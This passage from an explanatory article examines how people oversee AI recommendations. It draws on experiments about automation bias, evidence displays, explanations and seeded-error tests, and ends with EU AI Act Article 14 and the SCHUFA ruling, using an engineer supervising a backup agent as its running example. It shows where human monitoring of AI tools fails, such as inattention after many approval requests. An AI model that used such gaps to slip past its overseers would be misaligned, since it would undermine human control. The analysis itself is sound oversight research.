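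People who saw the AI's answer agreed with it 74% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for those who saw only the evidence. But the evidence-only group also disagreed with the AI more often when it was right (24% of the time, compared with 18%). Both groups took about 18 minutes, and the evidence-only group gave somewhat more accurate probabilities.

This trade-off looks better with an AI that is wrong half the time than it would with a good tool. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time. If the differences stayed the same, showing evidence instead would stop engineers from following about 21 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but would also lead them to reject about 60 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy would fall whenever the tool was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong recommendation then found the right answer.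 With the 90% tool, the change would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Evidence can also mislead people. Le and colleagues asked a separate group to explain their choices, and everyone in it who was given the evidence chose the same wrong price for one house, because the evidence strongly favoured that price.

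Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against an answer. In this experiment, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence took about ten seconds longer per decision than those who saw only the AI's estimate. They were also the least accurate of the five groups on average, although the differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of them opened the evidence every time. The AI was only slightly more accurate than people working alone, so no design could have helped much.

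Neither experiment involved experts making important decisions, which is the situation Miller had in mind. A company could reasonably try the idea for decisions such as whether to roll back a week of an agent's work, and keep simple recommendations for routine alerts.

### Support before anything goes wrong

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tried helping pilots before an emergency, so that they could reason for themselves when one came. Their program tracked the airports around the aircraft and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, even during normal flight. The researchers divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. One group had no AI support, one received recommendations once an emergency began, one had the continuous highlights, and one had the highlights followed by recommendations.

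On one simulated flight, the destination, Hamburg, closed about an hour before landing. The program recommended Hanover without taking into account that many other flights would be diverting there too. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

| Support | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
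| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. Continuous support may mislead fewer pilots than recommendations do, but groups of eight are too small to confirm this. The highlights also caused errors. They marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway good enough.

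The combination seems to have saved time when a passenger had a heart attack. Pilots with both kinds of support chose an airport 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many had already planned where they would go, so the recommendation only confirmed it. Planning ahead helped less when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

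The engineer's equivalent would be a screen that shows which jobs are running, which permissions have changed and which changes somebody has approved. An engineer who had noticed the owner's approval in the morning would recognise the later message as a mistake. The screen might not need much AI. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of the relevant information, which even the version without AI provided. But following the screen takes attention, and an engineer with forty agents to watch may not be able to do it.

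### Explanations that make checking easier

Explaining a tool's recommendations may not help overseers catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested people on three sets of tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and didn't improve their joint results.

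One probable reason is that an explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Suppose the tool writes, "Backups normally only need to read, so this change is outside the agent's task." The first half is true and the whole sentence sounds sensible, but it doesn't help the engineer find the approval.

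Explanations can still help if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain. They can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking is as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives them no new reason to make the effort.

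Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce people's reliance on wrong AI answers. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and an AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In a small maze, people can easily find the way out themselves, so the line saves them little work. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, following the line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. According to *AI Watchdog*, across five experiments with 731 people in total, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the maze without help.

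The tool could apply this by linking each claim to its source. For example, "No approval found for this folder" should link to the relevant page in the record of approved changes, so the engineer can check it in seconds. Three paragraphs on good backup practice would take longer to read and wouldn't show whether an approval exists.

In the mazes, the AI's mistake was visible in the explanation. The engineer won't always be able to see the mistake that way, because an oversight tool can leave out the one entry that contradicts its recommendation. The link should therefore open the full record rather than an extract the tool has chosen.

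### Fewer requests for approval

All of these measures require attention, and an engineer who receives dozens of messages a day has little to spare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered dozens of requests were less likely to block the dangerous command, perhaps partly because they had stopped reading them.

Checking everything can also be frustrating. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. Many went through the answers one by one, but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI marked badly. The researchers were studying what overseers need, and didn't test whether these approaches catch more mistakes.

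A company can let software settle the clear cases, as auto mode does. For the remaining cases, it can estimate what a check is worth:

value of a check = chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that the check reveals this × cost of following it

Suppose the tool is wrong one time in five and a check catches nine in ten of its mistakes. If a mistaken suspension costs $2,000, a check saves $360 on average, which is easily worth a minute of the engineer's time. If mistakenly blocking an agent from reading a public web page costs $1, a check saves 18 cents on average, which doesn't justify the minute. The company should also subtract the cost of any good advice the engineer wrongly rejects, which makes the second check even less worthwhile.

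The software may wrongly allow some actions without notifying the engineer, so someone should inspect a random sample of the actions it allows automatically.

### Do overseers still decide for themselves?

An approval rate can't answer this question. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and each accepts 900:

| | Careful engineer | Inattentive engineer |
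|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 890 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Good decisions, if rejecting wrong advice is enough | 980 | 820 |

The inattentive engineer accepts nine recommendations in ten regardless of whether they are right, and would do better to accept them all. The careful engineer improves on the tool considerably. To distinguish the two engineers, the company needs both figures that Le and colleagues calculated separately: the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of right advice that they reject. The first isn't enough alone, because an engineer who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly on it.

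To calculate both figures, somebody has to find out which recommendations were right. A colleague could investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the engineer's decision. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because a company that checks only rejections and known incidents will miss wrong advice that everyone followed. These investigations take time and uncover few mistakes if the tool is good. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a sample of 500 will contain about five wrong recommendations.

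Even then, the company won't know whether the tool caused the engineers' mistakes. It could find out by withholding the recommendation in some randomly chosen low-risk cases. Suppose that when the tool recommends suspending the agent, engineers who see the recommendation do so 80% of the time. If engineers who don't see it suspend the agent 75% of the time, they are mostly reaching their own decisions. If they do so only 20% of the time, the tool is making a large difference, for better or worse.

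### How many seeded errors are enough?

A company that sees too few real mistakes can add seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations that test whether the overseer catches them. The engineer might see "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence" about a change that the folder's owner has approved. If the engineer clicks "suspend", the software records the click, leaves the agent running and explains that it was a test. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

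A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If an engineer misses a share *m* of seeded errors, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 errors, this gives an upper limit of about 14% on the miss rate, so an engineer who catches all 20 could still be following one wrong recommendation in seven. With one miss in 20, the limit rises to about 22%. To bring it below 5%, the engineer has to catch 59 errors without a miss, and to bring it below 1%, about 299.

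Inserting 299 seeded errors at one a week would take almost six years. Inserting them faster would raise the share of wrong recommendations the engineer sees. If the company added 299 to 1,000 real recommendations from a tool that is right 99% of the time, that share would rise from 1% to about 24%. An engineer who noticed would be right to trust the recommendations less. The test would then measure how carefully people check a bad tool, and the engineer might start rejecting good advice as well.

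People can become more careful after an aid fails even once. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. Seeded errors are therefore useful for training but awkward for measurement, because they change the behaviour being measured.

The company could spread the errors over 20 engineers, 15 each. If they caught all 300, the team's average miss rate would be below 1% at 95% confidence. But an engineer who caught all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of errors, so the result is weak evidence about any one engineer.

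All these limits assume that seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones, so the company should base the seeded errors on mistakes the tool has made. It should stop inserting them during a real incident. It also needs to test for omission errors by planting a harmless unauthorised change and having the tool stay silent.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and gives particular attention to systems that provide information or recommendations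 for human decisions.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A tool that monitors a backup agent would usually not count as high-risk, so the engineer's company may have no such duty even then.

Knowing about a bias may do little to remove it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That goes too far if it means that training never helps, because students who had seen the life-support aid fail made fewer errors of the same kind. But warnings alone look weak. Bahner and colleagues warned every student, and about three-quarters still accepted the wrong diagnosis. With no unwarned group for comparison, the experiment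 can't rule out a small benefit. Still, a company that put a notice about automation bias on the engineer's screen would have little reason to expect fewer mistakes.

For some uses of biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation may matter, because in Skitka's experiment people working together in pairs followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone.

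Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA produced only a score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly serious effects. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

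A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision. The ruling sets no percentage for how often that person may agree with the score, and a high rate of agreement could simply mean that the score is good. A lender would have a better case that its staff really decide if it could show which evidence they consulted and how often they caught wrong scores. Suspending a software agent isn't a decision about a person, so the ruling wouldn't affect the engineer's usual work, but it could become relevant if the tool started recommending which employees to discipline for unauthorised changes.
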